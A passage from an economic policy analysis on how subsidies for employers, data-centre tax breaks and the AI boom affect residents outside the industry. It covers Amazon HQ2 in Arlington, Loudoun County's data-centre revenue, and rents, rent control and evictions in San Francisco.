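Proposition 2 also requires larger deposits when revenue from capital gains is unusually high. LAist's *Californians vote to grow the state’s savings amid AI-driven economic boom* (2026) links the measure to the AI windfall. The measure leaves less money for services during a boom but more to protect them afterwards, which should suit people who need the same help every year.

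Proposition 40 would have raised far more than any of the others in the short run. Its sponsor, a health workers' union, estimated that it would raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. That is about two-thirds of what California collects in income tax in a year. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent after billionaires spent $378 million against it (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*).

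Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and stop paying state income tax. If departures had cost the state $5 billion a year, the loss would have taken 20 years to equal the $100 billion, ignoring interest. But the payment was one-time, so the state would have needed other money for Medi-Cal once it was spent. Proposition 42 now prevents the legislature from trying a similar tax unless voters change the law again, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

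Under Washington's tax, an engineer earning $300,000 would owe nothing, and a founder with an income of $3 million would owe $198,000 a year. The revenue will go towards education, health care and other services.

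## Who pays when a government subsidises the employer?

Residents pay through higher taxes or fewer public services, whether or not they have a job. At least three in four subsidised firms would have made the same choice without a subsidy, so subsidies usually create far fewer jobs than officials announce. The poorest households can still gain, mainly where many people are out of work and the government doesn't cut school funding to pay for the subsidy.

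### What governments offer

American state and local governments spend about $50 billion a year on attracting, keeping or expanding particular firms and industries. Bartik estimates in *Improving State Economic Development Policies* (2021) that firms receive about $47 billion of this as tax breaks and cash grants. The other $3 billion pays for services such as training, business advice and access roads.

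Large deals usually combine several kinds of help. In 2008 Tennessee and its local governments offered Volkswagen $558 million to build a car plant with 2,000 jobs in Chattanooga. The table uses the breakdown in Slattery and Zidar (2020), *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*.

| Form of help | Value | What residents keep if the plant closes |
|---|---|---|
| State tax credits for jobs and investment | $200 million over 20 years | Nothing |
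| Property tax abatement (a lower local tax on the site) | $200 million over 30 years | Nothing |
| Free land | $81 million | The site, if the contract returns it |
| Roads and railway | $46.5 million | Roads and track |
| Training | $30 million | Workers' skills |

Residents without jobs help pay for these subsidies. A retired renter pays sales tax and, through the rent, part of the landlord's property tax. She may also depend on a bus route or clinic that loses funding. An abatement mostly reduces the revenue of local governments and schools, while a state tax credit spreads the cost over the whole state.

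### How to test whether a subsidy is worth it

A tax break costs the government nothing if the firm would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because there would have been no tax to collect. If the firm was coming anyway, the tax break is a gift to its owners. An analyst therefore has to start with the share of the promised jobs that exist only because of the subsidy, and then work out who fills them:

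residents who find work = jobs promised × share due to the subsidy × (1 + extra jobs per job) × share that go to non-employed residents

Suppose a state pays a technology firm $5,000 a year per job for ten years to create 1,000 jobs, for a total of $50 million. The jobs last 30 years. Each job leads to half an extra job, and residents without work fill a fifth of the resulting 1,500 jobs, in line with the American averages. Each of these residents gains $30,000 a year.

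Suppose each new job brings in $8,000 a year in state and local tax. Bartik estimates, as quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, that services for a larger population use up at least 90 per cent of new revenue on average. That leaves at most $800 a year per job. The table shows how the fiscal balance depends on the share of jobs that the subsidy caused.

| Share of jobs due to the subsidy | Total jobs caused | Residents who find work | Gain over 30 years | Gain per $1 of subsidy |
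|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | 300 | $306 million | $6.12 |
| 23.5% | 353 | 71 | $72 million | $1.44 |
| 12.7% | 191 | 38 | $39 million | $0.78 |
| 3.4% | 51 | 10 | $10 million | $0.21 |

Officials often assume the percentage in the top row when they announce subsidies. The other three percentages are medians from a review of 34 estimates. The review, Bartik (2018), *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, concludes that typical subsidies change between 2 and 25 per cent of firms' decisions. The median was 23.5 per cent in studies that probably overstate the effect, 12.7 per cent in all the studies, and 3.4 per cent in those with no obvious bias, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?*

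In the example, the subsidy breaks even if it accounts for about 16 per cent of the jobs, or 21 per cent with an annual discount rate of 3 per cent. At 12.7 per cent, the state spends $1.3 million for each resident who finds work. This calculation leaves out higher rents. It also leaves out raises for people who already have jobs, which may help explain why the Upjohn Institute finds a slight net benefit at 12.7 per cent.

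A subsidy that breaks even may still be a poor choice if the same money could do more elsewhere. Bartik estimated in 2021 that each job created costs about $200,000 through typical cash incentives, $80,000 through infrastructure and $40,000 through training designed for particular firms. Spending $50 million would therefore create about 250 jobs through cash or 1,250 through training. Firms that were coming anyway can use cash too, whereas training provides something small firms often can't arrange well themselves. But fewer firms need such training, so a state could not switch its whole budget to it.

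### Gains and losses by income

Bartik (2018), *Who Benefits From Economic Development Incentives?*, used a simulation to estimate how subsidies affect the incomes of each fifth of households, from poorest to richest. His baseline was the average tax incentive in the average state. He assumed that the state would pay for the incentive with both higher taxes and spending cuts, and that each job it caused would lead to 1.5 others, which is more than his later research supports.

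Residents as a whole gained about $1.20 for every $1 of subsidy, according to Bartik's summary, *Have We Reached Foxconn Level 5?* But the poorest and second-richest fifths lost income, as Dubb (2018) reports in *Do Corporate Tax Abatements Belong in Community Economic Development Strategies?* Poor households pay more than their share of sales taxes, while richer households get most of the increase in property values.

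If school cuts fund the subsidy, the overall gain becomes a loss, and income in the state falls by more than $4 for each $1 of subsidy. Adults gain jobs in the early years, but children who get worse schooling earn less throughout their working lives. According to Dubb, a 10 per cent cut in school spending eventually lowers local wages by 8 per cent.

Such cuts hurt the poorest fifth most. Bartik (2023) explains in a later presentation, *Who Benefits from Incentives?*, that this group has more children per person and that each child loses about as many dollars as a richer child. That loss is a larger share of a low income.

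The 2023 presentation applies the model to an invented project in Michigan with 10,000 jobs, a subsidy of $5,000 per job for 15 years, and one extra job for each direct one. The poorest fifth receive more than 10 per cent of the gains from higher employment and pay, twice their share of income. They still lose overall, because higher taxes and spending cuts cost them more than they gain. The table compares this with other versions of the model, including one from Bartik's 2019 book that Mijiyawa (2021) describes in *Better business incentives for better prosperity*.

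| Version | How the government pays | All residents | Poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, average state | Taxes and spending cuts | Gain | Lose |
| 2018, school cuts | School cuts only | Lose heavily | Lose heavily |
| 2019, average state | Household taxes only | Gain | Gain |
| 2023, average area | Half taxes, half cuts | Gain | Lose |
| 2023, distressed area | Half taxes, half cuts | Gain three times as much | Gain |
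| 2023, housing prices respond as in California | Half taxes, half cuts | Lose | Lose more |
| 2023, no tax increase | Spending cuts only | Lose heavily | Bear almost half the loss |

The poor did much better in the 2019 result. Their income rose by three times the average percentage, in a version where no school or other service lost money. Governments seldom promise to protect every service when they sign a deal, so the 2018 and 2023 versions are probably more realistic.

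These are averages for the poorest fifth, which includes job-seekers. Retired and disabled renters in that group could lose even in the versions where the group gains on average.

Larger subsidies give worse value because their cost rises much faster than their chance of changing a firm's decision. In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics maker Foxconn about ten times as much per job as the average deal. Bartik estimates that a subsidy of that size changes a firm's decision more than three-quarters of the time, compared with less than a quarter for an ordinary one. Residents get back only about 30 cents per $1. A technology firm that created five extra local jobs for each of its own would return about $4 per $1, but few places can expect a multiplier that large.

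### What large subsidies achieve

Slattery and Zidar studied 543 American subsidy deals worth more than $5 million each between 2002 and 2017. On average, a firm promised about 1,500 jobs and received at least $160 million, or more than $100,000 per job. They measured the effects by comparing counties that won a firm with the runners-up.

The winning counties gained roughly 1,100 to 1,500 jobs in the firm's own industry. Slattery and Zidar found no clear increase in other employment, in income or in the share of residents with jobs. House prices were about 4 per cent lower in winning counties than in the runners-up, but this difference is statistically weak and may continue an earlier trend.

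These comparisons would probably miss a modest benefit to people without work. The average county in the study had about 280,000 jobs and, judging by its employment rate, about 600,000 people. If 1,100 direct jobs led to 550 others and non-employed residents filled a fifth of all 1,650, the share of people with jobs would rise by less than 0.06 percentage points, well below the estimate's standard error of 0.2 points. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt forecasts of a transformed local economy, but provides little evidence about gains of the size Bartik expects.

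Chattanooga is a case of the first kind. Officials forecast that Volkswagen would bring 14,000 jobs in total. Employment in vehicle and other transport manufacturing rose by about 2,750 in the surrounding county, but Slattery and Zidar could not detect an increase in total employment. The runner-up, Huntsville in Alabama, was less than two hours' drive away and had offered at least $386 million. Much of the public money therefore went on shifting the plant's location a short distance.

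Earlier studies of very large new plants found wider benefits, including higher productivity at neighbouring factories. Those studies selected plants by the size of the investment, whereas Slattery and Zidar selected deals by the size of the subsidy, and a firm can win a large subsidy without helping its neighbours much.

Poor counties pay more per job. Subsidies averaged over $350,000 per job where average wages were below $40,000, compared with less than $100,000 where wages exceeded $100,000. The poorest counties rarely win subsidised employers at all, though larger subsidies there could make sense because a job does more good where work is scarce. Politics also affects spending. States raised incentives by more than 20 per cent in half of the cases in which a governor was seeking re-election, compared with a fifth of other cases.

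### Amazon in Arlington

In November 2018 Amazon chose Arlington, Virginia, across the river from Washington, for a second headquarters. It promised at least 25,000 jobs with an average salary of $150,000. Virginia agreed to pay $22,000 for each qualifying job, or $550 million for all 25,000. According to CoStar's *Amazon slows high-paying hiring at second headquarters near DC*, Amazon could earn another $200 million for a further 12,850 jobs, which is about $15,600 per job.

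Only 30 per cent of the public package was direct funding for Amazon, according to the Falls Church News-Press' *How much will it cost the sainted taxpayers of Arlington* (2019). Virginia also planned to double its annual number of computing graduates, which would add 25,000 to 35,000 graduates over two decades, according to the Governor of Virginia. The state expected to spend up to about $1.1 billion on this and $195 million on transport near the site. Graduates can work for any employer, and residents without cars can use the better public transport whether or not Amazon keeps hiring.

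By December 2025, Amazon had created 8,472 jobs, about a third of the 25,000. Janney (2026) reports in *Amazon's HQ2 hiring stalled in 2025* that the company added 293 qualifying jobs in 2024 and none in 2025. It has not started the second group of buildings, which has been on hold since 2023. ARLnow, a local news site, notes that the existing offices have empty desks and that Amazon's chief executive expects AI to reduce the company's white-collar workforce.

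Virginia pays Amazon only after the jobs exist, so the shortfall in jobs has also limited the cost. CoStar reported that Amazon was due to receive nearly $153 million in September 2026. That payment covers about 6,950 jobs. Arlington's separate grant depends on growth in hotel tax revenue, and its first payment was $81,745 (Janney, 2025, *Arlington pays Amazon HQ2 incentives for first time*).

Supporters argue that the state can't lose on such terms, but the payback time depends on how much it spends on services for newcomers. A single worker on $150,000 pays Virginia about $7,800 a year in income tax, which would recover the $22,000 in under three years if none of it went on services. If services used up 90 per cent of that tax, recovery would take about 28 years. The true figure is probably in between, because highly paid workers pay more tax than average and don't necessarily need more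 services.

Critics doubt that the payments made a difference. Maryland, which also borders Washington, made a rival offer worth about $8.5 billion, according to Route Fifty's *How Cities and States Can Stop the Incentive Madness* (2019). Amazon turned down far more money a few miles away, which suggests that it cared more about other things, such as the supply of graduates. If Amazon would have chosen Arlington without the $22,000 per job, Virginia's taxpayers gave that money to its shareholders.

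The effect on rents depends on where the staff live. The Washington region has about 2.4 million households. If each of the 8,500 jobs had brought a new household, demand for homes would have grown by about 0.35 per cent, enough to raise rents across the region by perhaps 0.2 per cent, or $4 a month on a $2,000 flat. If all these households had looked for homes in Arlington, demand there would have grown by about 7 per cent and rents by about 4 per cent. Many staff already lived in the region, so the actual effect should be smaller than 4 per cent. Comparing Arlington's rents before and after can't isolate Amazon's effect, because the pandemic, remote work and federal job cuts also changed demand. Amazon cites its Housing Fund, which finances affordable homes, as an offsetting benefit.

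New York, which Amazon chose at the same time, offered about $3 billion for 25,000 jobs, or $120,000 each. Supporters of the deal expected $27.5 billion in tax revenue over 25 years. Nonprofit Quarterly calculates that only $2.75 billion of this, less than the subsidy, would have been left after paying for the needs of a larger population. Amazon withdrew in February 2019 after local opposition. Later that year it leased offices in Manhattan for about 1,500 staff without the subsidy.

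### Data centres bring taxes but few jobs

A data centre, which houses the computers that run AI and other online services, employs few permanent workers compared with a headquarters. A typical one in Virginia has about 50, half of them contractors, according to a 2024 study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the state legislature's research body. Construction can employ about 1,500 people at its peak, but those jobs end when the building opens. Hardly any residents without work can expect a lasting job there.

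But the buildings and equipment are worth a great deal, and local governments can tax both. In Loudoun County, west of Arlington, assessors value data centres at $609 per square foot, about triple the value of other commercial property, according to *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, published by Bacon's Rebellion. At the county's rate of 80.5 cents per $100 of assessed value, a 250,000-square-foot building brings in about $1.2 million a year, or about $24,500 per worker if it employs 50 people. The county taxes equipment at $4.15 per $100, so servers assessed at $100 million add another $4.15 million.

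Data centres provide 45 per cent of Loudoun's local tax revenue in the 2027 budget year and 69 per cent of the growth in that revenue, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). Buddy Rizer, the county's head of economic development, says in the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia into a data hub* that this revenue saves the average homeowner about $3,800 a year. That equals a tax cut of 48 cents per $100 of value on a home worth about $790,000. Retired homeowners benefit as much as working ones, but retired renters benefit only if their landlords pass on the saving or the county spends more on services they use.

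Relying on one industry is also risky. Servers lose value quickly, so revenue depends on companies replacing them. Loudoun once overestimated its income because companies upgraded equipment more slowly than expected, and budget managers then considered a reserve of more than $70 million, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*.

Loudoun collects the property tax, but the whole state gives up sales tax. Virginia's exemption for data centre equipment cost the state about $1.6 billion in the 2025 budget year, though it was originally forecast to cost about $1.54 million a year. Both figures come from the *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* by the Loudoun County Democratic Committee, a critic of the exemption. The 2025 cost was about $180 per Virginian. Residents of a poor county with no data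 centres bear their share of it but get none of Loudoun's property tax.

Much of that $1.6 billion would not exist if companies had built elsewhere. In 2019 JLARC estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by exempt companies would not have come to Virginia without the exemption, far above the 2 to 25 per cent that Bartik found for ordinary subsidies. A high figure is plausible, since a company can put servers in any of several states and has to replace them often. The share may be lower now that Northern Virginia has so many data centres and fast connections between them. In spring 2026 the state Senate proposed ending the exemption to recover $1.9 billion, and the dispute held up the state budget, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*.

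### Electricity bills

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills if they use so much power that utilities have to build new plants and lines. In *Amazon's carbon-free energy projects contribute $11 billion to US GDP*, Hurst (2026), Amazon's chief sustainability officer, writes that the company covers all the costs of powering its data centres. JLARC found in 2024 that data centres in Virginia were paying their full share of existing costs, but projected that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, after inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040. For a disabled tenant on SSI, the upper figure is more than the $27 increase in the monthly benefit in 2026.

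Some of the cost has already appeared in wholesale markets. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. Its independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres, and customers far from any data centre share that bill.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024. A utility that sells more power can spread the fixed cost of its network over more customers. That advantage disappears once the network is full and the utility has to expand it, so the earlier pattern may not hold for the current boom. Virginia's regulator has approved separate terms that will require the largest users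 of the state's main utility, from 2027, to pay for most of the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it. This reduces the risk that households pay for power lines that go unused.

Local opposition has led companies to offer more. In October 2026 Amazon promised to spend over $1 billion in five years on community colleges, job training and other programmes near its data centres (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon pledges $1B to data center communities*). The same month it dropped plans for four data centres on a $427 million university site in Loudoun. It will instead give the county 25 acres worth $65 million and spend $5 million on housing (Potomac Local News, 2026, *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn*). The national pledge averages about $200 million a year, an eighth of the sales tax that Virginia alone gave up on all companies' data centres in 2025.

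## What has the AI boom done to San Francisco residents outside the industry?

The AI boom has raised housing costs much more clearly than it has created work for other residents. Rents for new tenants rose by about a fifth to a quarter in a year, while local employment seems to have grown little, if at all. Rent control has kept rents almost flat for many long-standing tenants, including retired and disabled people. But it protects them only while they stay, and higher market rents give landlords more reason to want them to leave.

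### Higher pay without many new jobs

San Francisco and neighbouring San Mateo County reportedly lost jobs in 2025, even in the information sector, which includes much of the software industry. Leisure and hospitality grew. Hiring at an AI firm doesn't raise local employment if other technology firms cut as many jobs. Shanti Singh of the advocacy group Tenants Together told The Frisc (2026), a local news site, that middle-class people facing technology layoffs were now also at risk of eviction.

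Some AI jobs pay very well. According to Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026), estate agents describe an influx of people in their twenties who can easily afford $10,000 a month in rent. A tenant spending 30 per cent of their income on that rent would earn $400,000 a year. California's tax records also show income tax from pay growing quickly while employment was flat.

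Local job multipliers measure the effects of new technology jobs, so they don't apply directly to a boom that consists largely of raises and share sales. Higher spending by technology workers can still create work. Suppose 10,000 of them each spend an extra $20,000 a year on local services, and half of it becomes wages. That would pay for 2,000 jobs at $50,000 each. If non-employed residents got 3 per cent of those jobs, which is Bartik's estimate for booming areas, about 60 would find work.

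The growth in hospitality fits this account, but tourism was recovering too. The San Francisco mayor's office's *News from the Office of the Mayor* lists announcements of record visitor numbers in May 2026 and, by October, more than $1 billion in economic impact from major events. Some of the new hotel and restaurant jobs would probably have appeared without AI companies.

### How much have rents risen?

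In September 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie's office said in *Mayor Lurie Unveils Sweeping Package With Immediate Actions* that San Francisco's median rent had risen by 25.6 per cent in a year, faster than in any other major American city. A few months earlier, The Frisc had reported a 19 per cent rise in rents for one-bedroom flats on two rental websites, Zumper and Apartment List.

Rent growth may have sped up between the two reports, but the figures also measure different things. Some indices take the median advertised rent, so they change when the mix of advertised flats changes. Others compare the rent of the same flat each time it is let. Some cover only the city, and others cover the whole metropolitan area, where rents may grow more slowly.

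A change in the mix of flats advertised can by itself account for a gap of this size. Suppose landlords advertise equal numbers of studios at $2,500 and two-bedroom flats at $4,500, for an average of $3,500. A year later, both kinds cost 20 per cent more, and two-bedroom flats make up 60 per cent of the listings. The average is now $4,440, an increase of 27 per cent, although the rent for each kind rose by only 20 per cent.

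None of these figures shows what the typical tenant pays, because most tenants don't move in a given year. If 15 per cent of tenants signed new leases at 25 per cent more and the rest paid 1.6 per cent more, the average rent would rise by about 5 per cent. The official consumer price index includes sitting tenants, so it usually shows much smaller and later changes than the rental websites do.

### Why did rents rise so quickly?

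Four causes overlap, and the available figures can't assign a share of the increase to each.

Part of the increase in rents reversed a fall during the pandemic, when many residents left. That fall had helped renters who moved in at the time. Christina Varner, who runs the San Francisco Rent Board, the city's rent control agency, told The Frisc that tenants were refilling flats that had been empty since the pandemic. In December 2025, the local news site Mission Local still described rents as heading back towards their pre-pandemic levels.

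Technology companies have also been calling staff back to the office, so people who moved away to work remotely need homes nearby again. But employers in other cities have done the same, and San Francisco's rents still grew fastest. This suggests a more local cause, which could be AI or recovery from a deeper slump.

AI wealth is easiest to see in the market for expensive homes. Michigan Public reports that the median sale price rose 25 per cent in a year, according to the estate agency Compass, and that 44 homes sold for at least $1 million over the asking price in June 2026. The sharpest increases were in a few rich neighbourhoods. ARY News' *AI gold rush upends San Francisco housing market* (2026) describes a seller willing to exchange a $3 million flat for shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, the two large AI companies based in the city.

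Both companies were still preparing to go public in September 2026. Zhao found that an ordinary technology listing raised nearby rents by 0.8 per cent and house prices by 1.9 per cent. Their listings would create far more wealth than an ordinary one. But part of the effect on housing has probably already happened, because staff have sold shares and home sellers can ask for more if they expect richer buyers soon.

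Housing supply has hardly responded. In 2024 the city authorised the fewest new homes since 2010, according to the mayor's office. By June 2026 only 2.2 per cent of homes in blocks of flats were vacant and available to rent, compared with 4.5 per cent in Oakland, across the bay, and 3.4 per cent in New York. Fortune (2026) points to the city's small area, 46.7 square miles for more than 826,000 people, and to zoning rules that have long limited where new homes can go.

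A small increase in demand can raise advertised rents a great deal when most tenants stay where they are. San Francisco has nearly 260,000 renting households. If a tenth of their homes come up for rent in a year, newcomers compete for about 26,000 flats. If almost nothing new is built, and tenants cut their use of housing by 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in rent, an 18 per cent increase in demand for those flats would raise advertised rents by 25.6 per cent. That is about 4,700 extra households, or less than 2 per cent of the city's renters. This rough calculation shows how rents could rise sharply in a city with little growth in employment.

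*SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that some people think rising rents and evictions have more complicated causes than a shortage of homes. A shortage explains why rents rise when demand does, but a landlord's decision to evict someone also depends on what the law allows and how much the eviction costs.

### What sitting tenants pay

The boom's effect on a tenant depends heavily on the age of the building. San Francisco's rent control covers most flats built before mid-1979 and limits annual increases to 60 per cent of local inflation. A weaker state law covers many newer flats once they are 15 years old and allows increases of 5 per cent plus inflation, up to 10 per cent in total. The table shows how each rule would have applied in spring 2026 to a tenant paying $2,000 a month.

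| Home | Highest annual increase | Extra rent each month |
|---|---|---|
| Flat under the city's rent control | 1.6% | $32 |
| Newer flat under the state limit | 6.3% | $126 |
| Flat less than 15 years old | No limit | $512 if it follows the median rent |

The boom has barely affected housing costs for, say, a retired woman who receives the average Social Security pension of about $2,070 a month and pays $1,500 for a rent-controlled flat. In 2026 her pension rose by 2.8 per cent, or about $56, while her landlord could add only $24 to her rent. According to the San Francisco Rent Board, the limit on rent increases will be 2.3 per cent from March 2027, so her landlord could then add about $35.

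If she had to move to a $3,500 flat, the rent would exceed her pension. She would probably have to leave the city, move in with relatives or find subsidised housing. David Blosser, leasing director at the rental agency RentSFNow, told Michigan Public that people who need to move become "financially trapped in place". He was talking about teachers and service workers, but a disabled tenant who can no longer climb the stairs has the same problem and cannot expect a raise.

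Some rent-controlled tenants can still face a large increase. A landlord who skips the permitted increase in some years can save it and add it later, a practice known as banking. Landlords can also pass on part of the cost of major building work.

Homeowners outside the industry are much better off, since a 25 per cent rise adds $300,000 to the value of a $1.2 million house. Owners outside the fashionable neighbourhoods have probably gained less. More than 60 per cent of the city's households rent, compared with about 35 per cent nationally, so a smaller share of its residents benefit.

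### Why a landlord may want a tenant to leave

California's Costa-Hawkins Rental Housing Act of 1995 lets a landlord charge a new tenant market rent, even in a rent-controlled apartment. Annual limits then apply to increases in that rent. The law also prevents cities from extending rent control to newer buildings and most single-family houses.

This reset makes an old tenancy costly to the landlord in a boom. Suppose the retired woman's flat would have rented for $2,800 a month a year ago and would rent for $3,500 now. The market rent has risen 25 per cent, but the gap between it and her rent has grown about 50 per cent, from $1,324 to $2,000 a month. Her landlord would now gain $24,000 a year if she left.

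A landlord can't legally evict her for that reason alone. One lawful option is a buyout, in which the landlord pays the tenant to leave. If the landlord paid her $50,000, he or she would recover it from the higher rent in 25 months. By then, the tenant would have spent the whole payment on the extra rent for a similar flat, and she would no longer have her cheap tenancy. Meg Heisler of the San Francisco Anti-Displacement Coalition, a tenants' group, told Mission Local that landlords pressure tenants into buyouts that are often too small to pay for another home in the city.

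Owners can also use the Ellis Act, a state law that lets them evict tenants in order to leave the rental business. They must then stop renting out the flats, but they can sell them. *The stunning speculator profit in Ellis Act evictions* (48 Hills, 2022) reports that the city's budget analyst found an average profit of $429,000 on flats emptied in this way. *San Francisco renters displaced by landlords will get more relocation assistance* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the city raised the basic payment to each displaced tenant by about 25 per cent, to $13,888, in November 2026. That is about 3 per cent of the earlier average profit, so it will help with moving costs but is unlikely to deter many owners.

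Diamond, McQuade and Qian's study of the city's 1994 extension of rent control suggests that some landlords find ways to remove tenants. The researchers compared newly covered buildings with similar ones built slightly later, which stayed exempt. Covered tenants were generally more likely to stay, but the effect was weaker where market rents had risen fastest. In those neighbourhoods, some younger tenants with short tenancies were less likely to stay than tenants without rent control.

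Landlords responded to rent control by converting some flats for sale, and these tended to attract richer residents. The higher rents that followed across the city cost other renters, including some who had not yet moved to San Francisco, about as much as covered tenants gained. The policy is valuable insurance for a retired tenant who already has a controlled flat, but it may have made it harder for a disabled person to find a flat today.

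Tenants' groups want cities to be able to extend rent control, but in 2024 California voters rejected Proposition 33, which would have allowed it. Landlords' groups opposed the measure, arguing that wider controls would discourage construction. Diamond and colleagues found that landlords did withdraw rental homes, which supports part of that argument, but they studied existing buildings and did not show how developers would respond.

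### How many people are losing their homes?

San Francisco landlords filed 1,488 eviction notices in the year to February 2026, 44 per cent more than the 1,033 filed the year before, according to the San Francisco Rent Board's *2025-2026 Rent Board Annual Report on Eviction Notices* (2026). The total includes 415 notices for unpaid rent, which landlords do not have to file. Without the unpaid-rent notices in either year, the number rose 43 per cent, from 749 to 1,073, so the increase is not just due to more complete reporting.

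| Landlord's stated reason | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the rental agreement | 151 | 331 |
| Nuisance | 288 | 405 |
| Owner or relative moving in | 85 | 98 |
| Major building work | 104 | 93 |
| Ellis Act | 35 | 50 |

Accusations of breaking the lease or causing a nuisance account for more than 90 per cent of the increase. It seems more likely that landlords have become readier to act on behaviour they once tolerated, because a vacant flat is worth more, than that tenants have suddenly behaved so much worse. In October 2026 Myrna Melgar, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a clearer definition of nuisance because she believes landlords can abuse the current one (Palma, 2026, *S.F. supervisor looks to restrict when landlords can evict 'nuisance' tenants*).

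An eviction notice doesn't always lead to an eviction, since the tenant may fight it or settle, so The Frisc compared the notices with court cases and sheriff's lockouts. Landlords brought 3,654 eviction cases to court in 2025, about 19 per cent more than in the year to June 2024. Sheriff's deputies carried out 924 lockouts, in which they physically remove a tenant who has lost in court. That was up from 819 in 2024, and equal to about one lockout for every 280 renting households. Many other tenants leave before a lockout, but nobody knows how many.

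Evictions did not clearly accelerate in 2026, even though rents did. There were 436 lockouts in the first half of the year, slightly less than half the 2025 total, and the rate of new court cases barely changed. By 10 September the mayor's office had counted more than 1,000 eviction notices. A count of 1,000 by that date would put the annual rate at about 1,440, close to the 2025 figure and well below the 2,173 notices that the Rent Board recorded in 2016, during an earlier technology boom.

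These counts do not show whether the tenants had jobs. The nearest evidence is a regional study, cited by The Frisc, in which 53 per cent of San Francisco's lockouts in 2023 were in areas mainly home to groups such as low-income renters, disabled people, people over 75 and people of colour. The tenants who lost their homes may not have belonged to those groups, and the figures predate the recent rise in rents.

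Homelessness has not clearly risen with rents. In May 2026 the mayor's office announced the lowest level of unsheltered homelessness in 15 years. That figure leaves out people in shelters, so it can fall when a city adds shelter beds, and it predates the summer's rent increases. Advertised rents may also be a poor guide to homelessness because, under rent control, they don't affect a low-income tenant until the tenancy ends.

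### The "rent emergency"

On 10 September 2026, Lurie called the rise in rents an emergency and announced six proposed city laws and more than $30 million in spending, but he invoked no special legal powers. Mission Local (2026) observed that the measures were meant mainly to keep existing tenants in their homes, not to make the city affordable for people who might move there later.

Most of the money was for very poor people. Federal funding for a group of emergency housing vouchers runs out at the end of 2026, four years earlier than the city had expected. Lurie proposed $27 million, or about $41,500 per household, to keep about 650 extremely low-income households in their homes while the city moves them to other federal subsidies. The money could prevent several hundred people from becoming homeless, but it replaces help they already had and gives nothing to those still waiting for a voucher.

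The city's 2026–27 budget also added $1.1 million in rent subsidies for older and disabled adults. At $1,000 a month each, this would help about 90 people for a year, a tiny number in a city of this size.

By late November the city had enacted much of the package.

| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid rent | No eviction unless the tenant owes more than a month of federal fair market rent | In force from 29 November 2026 |
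| Legal help | Full representation for 400 more households | Signed 19 November |
| Sudden increases | Limit of 10 per cent a year on banked increases and building charges | Signed 19 November |
| Ellis Act | 25 per cent higher payments to displaced tenants | Approved in November |
| Housing vouchers | $27 million for about 650 households | No separate signing announced by 23 November |

The rule on unpaid rent gives the most protection to tenants with old, cheap leases. According to GrowSF (2026), a local advocacy group that supports the rule, the threshold for a one-bedroom flat is $2,977. The retired woman who pays $1,500 could miss one month's rent and almost all of a second before her landlord could evict her for it. A newcomer who pays $3,500 would cross the threshold after missing one payment. Both tenants would still owe the money.

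Legal representation probably helps too. The mayor's office cites regional research in which tenants with a lawyer for their whole case were 39 per cent more likely to keep their homes than those with limited legal help. Some of that difference may be because lawyers take on stronger cases. The cap on sudden rent increases mostly delays them. If a landlord had banked increases worth 18 per cent, the retired woman's rent would rise by $150 a month in the first year instead of $270, and most of the rest would be added in the second.

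Heisler called the package incomplete. She welcomed the money for lawyers but said that too many tenants leave before their cases reach court and that landlords can add other charges to a long-standing tenant's rent. The Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, supported the campaign to inform tenants and landlords of their rights. It argued that businesses need workers who can stay in the city, an argument that offers little to residents who don't work.

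### Building more homes

These protections do not add housing. In December 2025 the city allowed taller and denser buildings in its western and northern neighbourhoods, the first such change there since the 1970s. Groups that campaign for more construction say Lurie has not gone far enough. Any new buildings will take years, too long to help a tenant who has an eviction notice and must leave within weeks or months.

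More building can also displace tenants if developers demolish their homes. A law that took effect in February 2026 requires developers to provide three and a half years of rental aid to lower-income tenants they displace. A single person qualifies with an income of up to $87,300.

In July 2026 the Board of Supervisors cut the share of affordable homes that developers must include in new projects from 15 to 5 per cent. Supporters argued that this would encourage construction, but accepted that high costs and trouble raising finance were still holding many projects back (Maxwell 2026, *SF Supes Reduce Affordable Housing Requirement*). Developers would now have to build three times as many homes in total to produce the same number of affordable ones. If construction rises by less than that, rents could still ease for people who can pay close to the market price, but a disabled tenant on SSI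 would have fewer new homes to apply for.

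## What changes when the technology also replaces workers?

A technology that replaces workers benefits the places where its makers and owners live and hurts the places where the replaced workers live. American areas that adopted more industrial robots lost jobs and pay relative to other areas. Studies of AI so far find lower pay and less hiring in office jobs, but little sign that workers are being pushed out of employment altogether. Local job losses can help retired renters by lowering rents, but they are likely to hurt job-seekers in the same city.

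### Where the money goes

Suppose a call centre employs 100 people at $50,000 a year each, and software takes over a fifth of their tasks at half the cost. The centre now needs only 80 people to handle the same calls, so its town loses $1 million a year in pay. The software firm, probably in another city, receives $500,000. The other $500,000 goes to the call centre's owners, or to its customers as lower prices.

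In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) call the loss of tasks the displacement effect. A productivity effect works against it, because lower costs let firms sell more and leave people with more to spend on other things. If wages are the call centre's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its prices fall by 10 per cent. If sales then grow by 11 per cent, it needs 89 people, and sales would have to grow by 25 per cent for it to keep all 100.

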